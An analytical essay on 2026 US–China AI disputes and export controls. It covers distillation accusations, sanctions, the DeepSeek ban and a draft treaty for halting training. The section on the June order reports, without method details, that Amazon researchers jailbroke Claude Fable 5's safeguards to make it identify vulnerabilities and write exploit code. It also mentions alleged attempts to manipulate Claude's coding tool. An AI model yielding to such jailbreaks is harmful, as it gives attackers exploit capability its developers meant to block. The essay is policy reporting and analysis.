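Private companies made the accusation before the US government did. Anthropic, an American AI developer, claimed that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to CNN. On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"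 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the memo came shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

The Chinese embassy called the memo pure slander. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the remarks had no evidence behind them. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) gives the same reply as "utterly groundless". The objection was fair given the memo's wording, because a government that says it has "information indicating" something has not shown that information to anyone.

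In July Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3, and American officials began to talk about sanctions. *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the charges lacked any factual or legal basis and called the American approach "AI hegemony". The ministry pointed out that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as leading American ones, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The point about timing is weak, because a developer can copy from an earlier American model and still release its own product alongside the next one. The charge of a double standard is more serious, but it is hard to judge without knowing whether the American companies had permission.

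The most detailed accusation came on 8 September. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes what the agencies alleged against each one:

| Company | Alleged distillation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
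| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Reasoning and training data, with attempts to manipulate Claude's coding tool |
| StepFun | Reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

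The advisory also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for $5.6 million, a figure that had alarmed investors. The agencies said it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. They were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that this does not mean the government directed them.

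This was much more detail than the White House had offered in April, and CNN judged that it put more evidence behind the earlier accusations. But the listed dates, models and methods were still mostly allegations. To check them, an outsider would need the American companies' records of who had used their models, and matching records from China. Such detail could inform only outsiders, since the accused companies already know what they did. None of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment.

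In the advisory, the agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, which could make distrust worse. A Chinese customer wrongly suspected of copying would receive poorer answers and would never learn of the accusation or see the evidence for it.

Chinese officials replied within about a day. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the embassy in Washington, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, asked the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", and said the two countries should cooperate more (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign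 Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and added that many AI companies used distillation, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026).

Complete usage records might prove that the alleged copying took place, but the two governments could still disagree about whether it was wrong. The advisory accused the Chinese companies of breaking American companies' terms of use, while the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of distillation that crosses the line into theft. Breaking a contract is not always theft, and Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had argued in May that Washington was presenting a widely accepted industry technique as a crime.

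### A case tried in open court

Far more of the evidence against Linwei Ding was public. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that he had not meant to use them for his own company or for China.

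The judge later dismissed the espionage convictions but left those for theft. In September the engineer was sentenced to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Economic espionage under American law requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, so as long as the dismissal stands, no conviction in the case ties the theft to Beijing.

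On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, on MiraclePlus, which helps new companies start up, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning. Ding's trial does not settle the dispute, because the jury was judging him and not the investors. The sanctions on MiraclePlus and the three linked entities therefore rest on the State Department's word.

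The Commerce Ministry objected the next day, calling the sanctions malicious and saying Chinese achievements had nothing to do with the "so-called" theft of trade secrets. In the statement as reported by Xinhua, China's state news agency, the ministry did not mention that the judge had thrown out the espionage counts, although that would have helped its case. A company that hopes to get off a list has little to gain from a national quarrel, and MiraclePlus responded more quietly, saying it expected to have the sanctions lifted through "candid communication". Ren had also tried to calm things in 2019.

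### The order against DeepSeek

Also on 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. It does not apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The secretary had signed it on 24 July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, so it had been in force for almost three months by then.

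The order relied on risks that outsiders could largely examine, such as DeepSeek storing users' data in China, where the state has wide powers to obtain it. It did not accuse the company of spying. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) adds that the department cited open research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The warning that the models "may contain malware" raised only a possibility. It resembles the old case against Huawei, because the same could be said of any foreign product.

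Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) described a broader ban to the Chinese public, an order to stop using AI products from Chinese companies in general, and did not name DeepSeek. Its readers would learn that Washington had excluded a whole national industry but not which security faults it had alleged, so publishing the evidence would do little to inform them.

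The order was also one of many restrictions. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* lists American measures against Chinese drones, internet routers, telecommunications companies and the laboratories that test electronic devices. With so many measures at once, nobody can attribute a change in Chinese opinion to any one of them.

### Whether the evidence changed the reply

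The four official accusations of 2026 can be set beside the answers they received:

| American measure | What the public could examine | Chinese official reply |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, 23 April | A claim to have information | "Utterly groundless"; "pure slander" |
| Advisory on distillation, 8 September | Six companies, with models, dates and methods | "False allegations"; a deliberate attack; many companies distil |
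| Sanctions over the Ding case, 19 October | A jury trial of Ding, but only an official account of his investors | Malicious; "so-called" theft |
| Order against DeepSeek, public on 19 October | Data practices and published security research | The United States overstretches the idea of national security |

More evidence did not lead the Chinese government to concede anything. The Fudan essay had argued in May that distillation is normal, and in July the Commerce Ministry was already accusing American companies of the same practice, so that defence was not a retreat forced by the detail of the September advisory. Small changes of wording are also weak evidence of a shift, because they can come from translation. CNN translated Mao's reply as "unfounded accusations", which means that proof is missing, while the ministry's own English transcript has "false allegations", which means that the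 charge is untrue.

Chinese officials' responses seem to have depended more on the kind of accusation than on the proof. They denied American claims that Chinese companies had done something, but when the Department of Homeland Security called a product risky, they objected to the American idea of security and, as far as the reports show, did not deny that DeepSeek keeps data in China. A government that justifies a restriction by citing a risk may therefore avoid an argument over facts, but will probably face one over its motives.

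Four replies are too few to prove any of this, and the measures differed in more than their evidence. Sanctions hurt particular companies, while an advisory only warns people. The September and October replies also came after the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI, which gave Beijing a reason to urge cooperation regardless of the evidence. A ministry that answers within a day is using standard phrases and would probably issue the same denial whether the charge was true or false, so outsiders learn very little from it, as with North Korea.

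Still, the replies committed China to very little. In October the Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" without naming any. Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese citizens tolerate vague threats that come to nothing, so such language leaves the government free to negotiate. Mao had also left room for negotiation in September, rejecting the charge in one sentence and asking for more cooperation in the next.

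Chinese state media also cite accusations against China that turn out to be wrong. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) reports that Fox News apologised on air after a guest, the investor Kevin O'Leary, claimed that Chinese money was funding opponents of data centres in Utah. The newspaper concluded that charges against China "need not be substantiated" to shape American opinion. O'Leary was not an American official, but readers who already doubt American charges may not make that distinction.

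### The September call to slow AI down

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, and said that pacing the technology would require cooperation with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

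This is the closest thing so far to a test of how Chinese officials would receive a foreign demand to train AI more slowly, although it was not an order and the argument for it was public. On Monday Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that everyone should promote open AI development together. The Insider, following The Washington Post, translates his phrase as "threat narratives", which is milder than Xinhua's English version. Guo did not say whether the technology was as dangerous as Amodei claimed.

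The state-run *Global Times* portrayed the essay as part of a foreign plot, calling it a Cold War playbook for AI "packed with containment provisions targeting China". According to The Insider's summary, the newspaper's commentary also said the real aim was to slow Chinese development through technological barriers and control of the rules.

The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be very dangerous for Americans and everyone else, and he wanted Washington to keep its limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He was therefore asking a rival to help slow the race while the United States kept its advantage. Lizzi C. Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, told The Korea Times that Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation could mean on those terms. Trump gave further grounds for suspicion when he said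 that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down the calls for a slowdown.

Amodei's critics in Beijing could base their suspicion of a plot on his own words, without any secret evidence. A sender that published the proof behind a halt would not dispel this kind of suspicion if it also asked, in the same document, for measures that only weaken the target. It might do better to leave those measures out, although it would then give up leverage it may think it needs. This too is an inference, because Amodei was a company executive with no power to impose anything.

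It is safer to read an essay by Chen, the minister of state security, as his settled view than as part of the same response, where some accounts place it. The essay came out on the same weekend as Amodei's, and The Korea Times dates it to the same Saturday, so Chen had probably written it beforehand. The Insider's report says he linked the proposal directly to American export controls, but the words quoted from the essay concern restrictions on technology and do not mention a slowdown.

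Chen took the dangers of AI seriously. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities quickly and at scale, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. He cited the capabilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He and Amodei agreed that AI had become a powerful means of attack, but each worried most about the other's country having it. A minister with these views could accept limits on AI in principle and still refuse an order that left American laboratories ahead.

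All of these replies came from officials and state media. They show what the government wanted people to think, and perhaps what some officials believed, but they don't show what the public thought.

### Chinese arguments for managing the risk together

The Chinese government's position leaves room for agreement. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai with a speech on building "a just and equitable system" for governing the technology, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). An order from Washington that rested on classified evidence would be hard to describe as "equitable".

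*中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University on AI in China and the United States, discusses safety and other areas where the two countries could work together. Xiao Qian argues there that they should not neglect cooperation on AI safety. She had noticed that discussion before Trump's visit to Beijing was mostly about tariffs, trade and semiconductors. Her centre has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, so contact between experts continued through most of the disputes over Huawei and chips.

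Scholars who resent American policy can still support working with the United States. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, an article on AI rivalry in Trump's second term, describe American policy as a system of sanctions that puts America first and plays down ethics. They also see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, technical standards and the spread of intelligent weapons, and they want arrangements for managing a crisis. A sender that had to explain a halt in China would need people like these. However, scholars who publish through state universities seldom stray far from official policy. All of these works also appeared before the September call for a slowdown, so they are not evidence of how their authors received it.

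In April 2026 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua met Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, at the Royal Society in London. They signed a statement, described in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), that called on governments to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The scientists warned that groups with little technical skill and no state backing might within a year be able to carry out some attacks that only governments can manage now. China and the United States can act on that warning without accusing each other of anything.

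## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two American AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the danger. Citizens of America's allies lost access because one American company had reported a fault in another's product, though the department was not accusing those allies of anything.

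### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get round such safeguards with unusual prompts, a practice called jailbreaking.

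On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told American officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials talked to Anthropic for hours early on 12 June but could not persuade it to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

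Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed a letter requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times (2026) quoted it. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

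Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to warn them promptly of serious jailbreaks.

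### What the government said and what Anthropic knew

The Commerce Department declined to comment on the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the first days in a post on X on 13 June. Fortune (2026) reports that he said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly backed putting national security first but offered no evidence about the fault. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

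Officials also faced suspicion that they were punishing Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes an earlier dispute in which the company refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a supply chain blacklist. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order.

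Anthropic, which had an interest in minimising the fault, gave a different account on the night of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a particular behaviour but does not defeat the safeguards in general. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

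The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked details, but in the same statement it said it had watched a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Sacks's claim that Amodei dismissed the jailbreak as minor also implies that Amodei knew roughly what it was. Anthropic seems to have known much of the evidence without any assurance that it had seen the whole case.

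*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who says the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this with it. If the source is right, Anthropic spent the first days of the dispute publicly rebutting a charge about safeguards while officials also had another charge in mind. An accused party can answer only the accusations it knows about, and outsiders who hear a convincing answer can't tell whether it covers all of them.

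### How strong the evidence was

According to Anthropic's post of 30 June, the Amazon researchers' technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its first statement, Anthropic had mentioned only finding and fixing flaws, which made the problem sound milder.

Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If these tests are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did not deprive them of the ability that Amazon had demonstrated. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was out of proportion.

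Some officials may have come to share this view. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of those involved later considered the document misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The government had also decided quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

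Anthropic never denied that the technique got past a safeguard, so this was not a false accusation like the one about the *Yinhe*. The dispute was about how much harm the technique could do. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

### Reactions outside the United States

The European Commission responded mildly. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports. He also said the order further illustrated why Europe needs technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* adds that he called the security problem a shared challenge.

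French politicians were blunter, and they agreed across party lines that France needed its own AI. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes Gabriel Attal, a centrist former prime minister, comparing Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage for much of the world's oil. The Socialist leader Olivier Faure said the French now had to rely on themselves first. Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally wanted more support for Mistral, the leading French AI developer, while the conservative Bruno Retailleau wanted the state to buy from domestic suppliers. On the far left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon called the order a political settling of scores between the White House and Anthropic and proposed UN negotiations on AI.

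In Britain, Al Carns, who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative former security minister, said the order was the inevitable result of technology shaping warfare, not a misunderstanding or a mistake. He blamed Britain's own energy costs and its emphasis on safety. Rennolds's *'Wake-up call'* also quotes the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders, whose first demand was "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!" and who also wanted the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

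Asian users lost the models too. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that selected Indian government agencies and companies had recently gained access to Mythos. It also covers Anthropic's deals with two large Indian companies, TCS and Infosys. One business report cannot show how Indian officials or the public felt about the order, but concern about dependence already existed there. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) notes that delegates at an AI summit in New Delhi in February had discussed a coalition of "middle powers" to secure their own AI.

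The European remarks are evidence of backlash among politicians and officials, but they do not show whether voters were angry or any government gained support.

### Building models or bargaining for access

European leaders also tried to get the models back. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron led the talks, which Amodei attended. Macron expected progress, Euronext reports.

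Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin told a German science media service that Europe must develop and run its own models, because Americans can switch theirs off at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment like the one that created the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5, and preferred that it secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

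The June order shows a weakness in relying on contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers but had to obey the US government, so a contract with the company would not have preserved their access. Röttger's proposal would work only if the US government was also bound by the arrangement or feared the consequences of breaking it, which is presumably why he included trade policy.

Europe could not quickly build its own models either. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, said Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years and that Europe lacked the necessary data centres and electricity. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, the technology investor Dada and seven co-authors argue for both building models and negotiating access to American ones. They say Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, against more than 75% in the United States,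 and that European attempts to build frontier models might fail. They therefore want middle powers to pool what they control, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, and use it to bargain for access.

### Secrecy, dependence and nationality

Rennolds and Journal du Net together quote ten European politicians, none of whom complains in those remarks that Washington had withheld its evidence. Nearly all talk about dependence or sovereignty. Mélenchon came closest to calling the security reason a pretext, but he thought the real quarrel was with Anthropic, not France. Édouard Philippe, another former prime minister, said the United States was subjecting AI to its "logic of power". The journalists chose these quotations, mostly from social media in the first days, so the politicians may have said more about secrecy elsewhere.

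Publishing the Amazon report on 12 June would not have answered the complaint about dependence, because European users would still have lost the models. It might even have made them angrier if Moussouris was right about the contents, because they would have learned that Washington had cut them off over routine defensive work. Disclosure helps a government that imposes a restriction only if the evidence looks strong enough to justify it.

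Secrecy bothered lawyers and technical experts more. The Harvard Law Review described the order as "a secret letter issued without warning". Rieck complained that the reasons for American decisions could be opaque. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) objected to the lack of notice, which is a separate issue because a government can give notice without revealing its evidence. The secrecy also made it harder for European governments to judge whether their own users were in danger, but they did not need to see the evidence to conclude that they depended on Washington.

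Excluding people by nationality caused a separate grievance. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 countries were "quite annoyed and upset" by the different treatment of non-Americans. Christakis, who holds a chair in AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, pointed out that the order excluded a French or British expert defending a power grid but not an American criminal.

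Yet Christakis rejects the popular claim that Washington used a "kill switch" against Europe, concluding that officials probably excluded foreigners because export law restricts what foreigners receive. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When the company refused, they needed a legal power they could use at once. Export controls provide no obvious way to stop Americans using an American product at home. Emergency economic powers would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat largely from abroad, and no agency has a general power to recall AI software.

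This is a plausible account of the original order, but it fits the later relaxation less well. Anthropic says the approval of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and four days later it was still negotiating access for international partners. Foreign employees of those American organisations could use the model, so personal nationality mattered less by then, but a hospital or power company in an allied country still had to wait. Before the order, Anthropic had already trusted selected organisations in more than 15 countries with access to Mythos, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

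The reactions suggest that politicians were angriest about losing access and the dependence this exposed, that officials and diplomats were angry about unequal treatment, and that the missing evidence was a smaller complaint. They do not show exactly how much each grievance contributed to the backlash. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it.

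### From speeches to spending

The calls for European AI came soon after the European Commission proposed laws to support European chips, cloud computing and AI on 3 June, nine days before the order. Nolan reports that the plan aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years and would triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The order may have helped the plan politically, but it cannot have caused the plan or earlier steps such as the European Parliament's replacement of Google with the French search engine Qwant.

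The plan would also require less of governments than the speeches had called for. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. A government that really feared being cut off would probably want a stricter rule, although it would have to pay for it.

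Companies changed their behaviour even less in the first weeks. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes researchers who say that most European businesses still choose AI for its performance and price. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". In May, before the order, the French defence company Thales signed a partnership with Google to provide a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. That deal shows what firms preferred before the warning, but not whether they ignored it.

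Some companies reduce the risk by using several suppliers. Siemens uses American and European models as well as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Renault has a similar mix, as does ChapsVision, a French company that Retailleau had named as capable of competing with the American giants. This approach protects a company against one government's order and costs less than buying only European products. American restrictions could also push some allied firms towards Chinese models, which the American government presumably does not want.

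The evidence about companies comes from June, which was too early for most of them to have ended a contract or built a substitute. Chinese firms' own chips and software improved after years of restrictions, whereas Europeans got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, expected any effect on allies' dependence to appear over the longer term.

### What the order did not require of foreigners

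Mistral and other foreign developers could still train new models, so European governments had no restriction to obey or secretly break. Their politicians demanded more European models, which a halt could forbid. This is an inference, but if a halt caused the same resentment, it could strengthen support for the work it was meant to stop.

Anthropic, the only party that had to comply, rejected an informal request, then obeyed a binding order within about five hours while publicly disputing the reasons for it. This shows that an organisation can comply without accepting the evidence. But Anthropic is an American company subject to American law, and a foreign government would not face the same legal compulsion.

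The dispute was also brief because the problem could be fixed. Anthropic trained a new classifier, officials tested it, and the controls ended. Eighteen days was little time to see whether Europeans' anger would grow or fade. Another halt might depend on a danger that no one can fix, and the target would then have to accept an open-ended loss.

Most of the governments that complained were American allies. They could raise the matter with Trump at the G7 within days, and many wanted the American product back more than an admission of error from Washington. An ally's order may still hurt more in one respect, because people expect better treatment from a friend. Newsday reported from Evian that the affair had fuelled European distrust of American dominance in AI.

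## How a government might answer an order to halt AI training on evidence it cannot see

The United States and China lead AI development and have agreed to talk about its dangers, but neither government has accepted a slowdown. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments promised another AI dialogue by November and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it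 artificial intelligence.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described American plans for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings and keep humans in control of the technology. VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

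Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". A rule about who may launch an attack does not limit which models developers can train.

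Trump had told the summit earlier that day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good" (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). The next day he said the United States and China could set up safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A Chinese official who agrees with Cui would probably distrust an American request to stop training, whatever evidence came with it.

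### What a draft agreement would let the accused see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement, with commentary, on how a halt might work. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably escape human control. Their draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

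The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

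The draft treats any unauthorised training above the numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show only that a training run took place and exceeded the limits, and doesn't need secret evidence that the particular model is dangerous.

The draft also lets its technical body order a pause in one training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring reveals capabilities or behaviour the body judges "worrisome". The pause lasts until the body considers the work safe. The article that creates this power doesn't require the body to explain its findings to the government concerned. That government would at least have the model and could test it, whereas Iran couldn't test documents it saw only on a screen.

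An Executive Council would decide whether a state had broken the agreement. At first, only the United States and China would be members, and both would have to consent to its decisions. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and probably a finding against itself. France or India would have no such protection unless the council admitted them. An order based on undisclosed evidence is therefore more likely to be issued against a country outside the council, at least under the formal procedure.

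National intelligence agencies would supply much of the evidence. Scher and colleagues call the parties' own information gathering a "key source", and they decided against giving the technical body an intelligence service because that would be unprecedented. The body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China unfiltered, but it would also have to protect secrets that governments shared with it. The commentary suggests borrowing the rule that an agency may not pass on shared intelligence without the supplier's consent. A similar restriction kept the IAEA from giving Iran copies of the alleged studies. Scher and colleagues also cite the IAEA's use of foreign intelligence on North Korea and Iran as precedents, but both countries called that intelligence forged.

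Under the draft, a state that suspects another must notify it, along with the council and the head of the technical body. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI. If the answer does not resolve the matter, the council supplies "appropriate information in its possession" and can hold closed technical sessions. The draft doesn't define "appropriate", and neither the article on disputes nor the one on intelligence gives the accused a right to examine the evidence.

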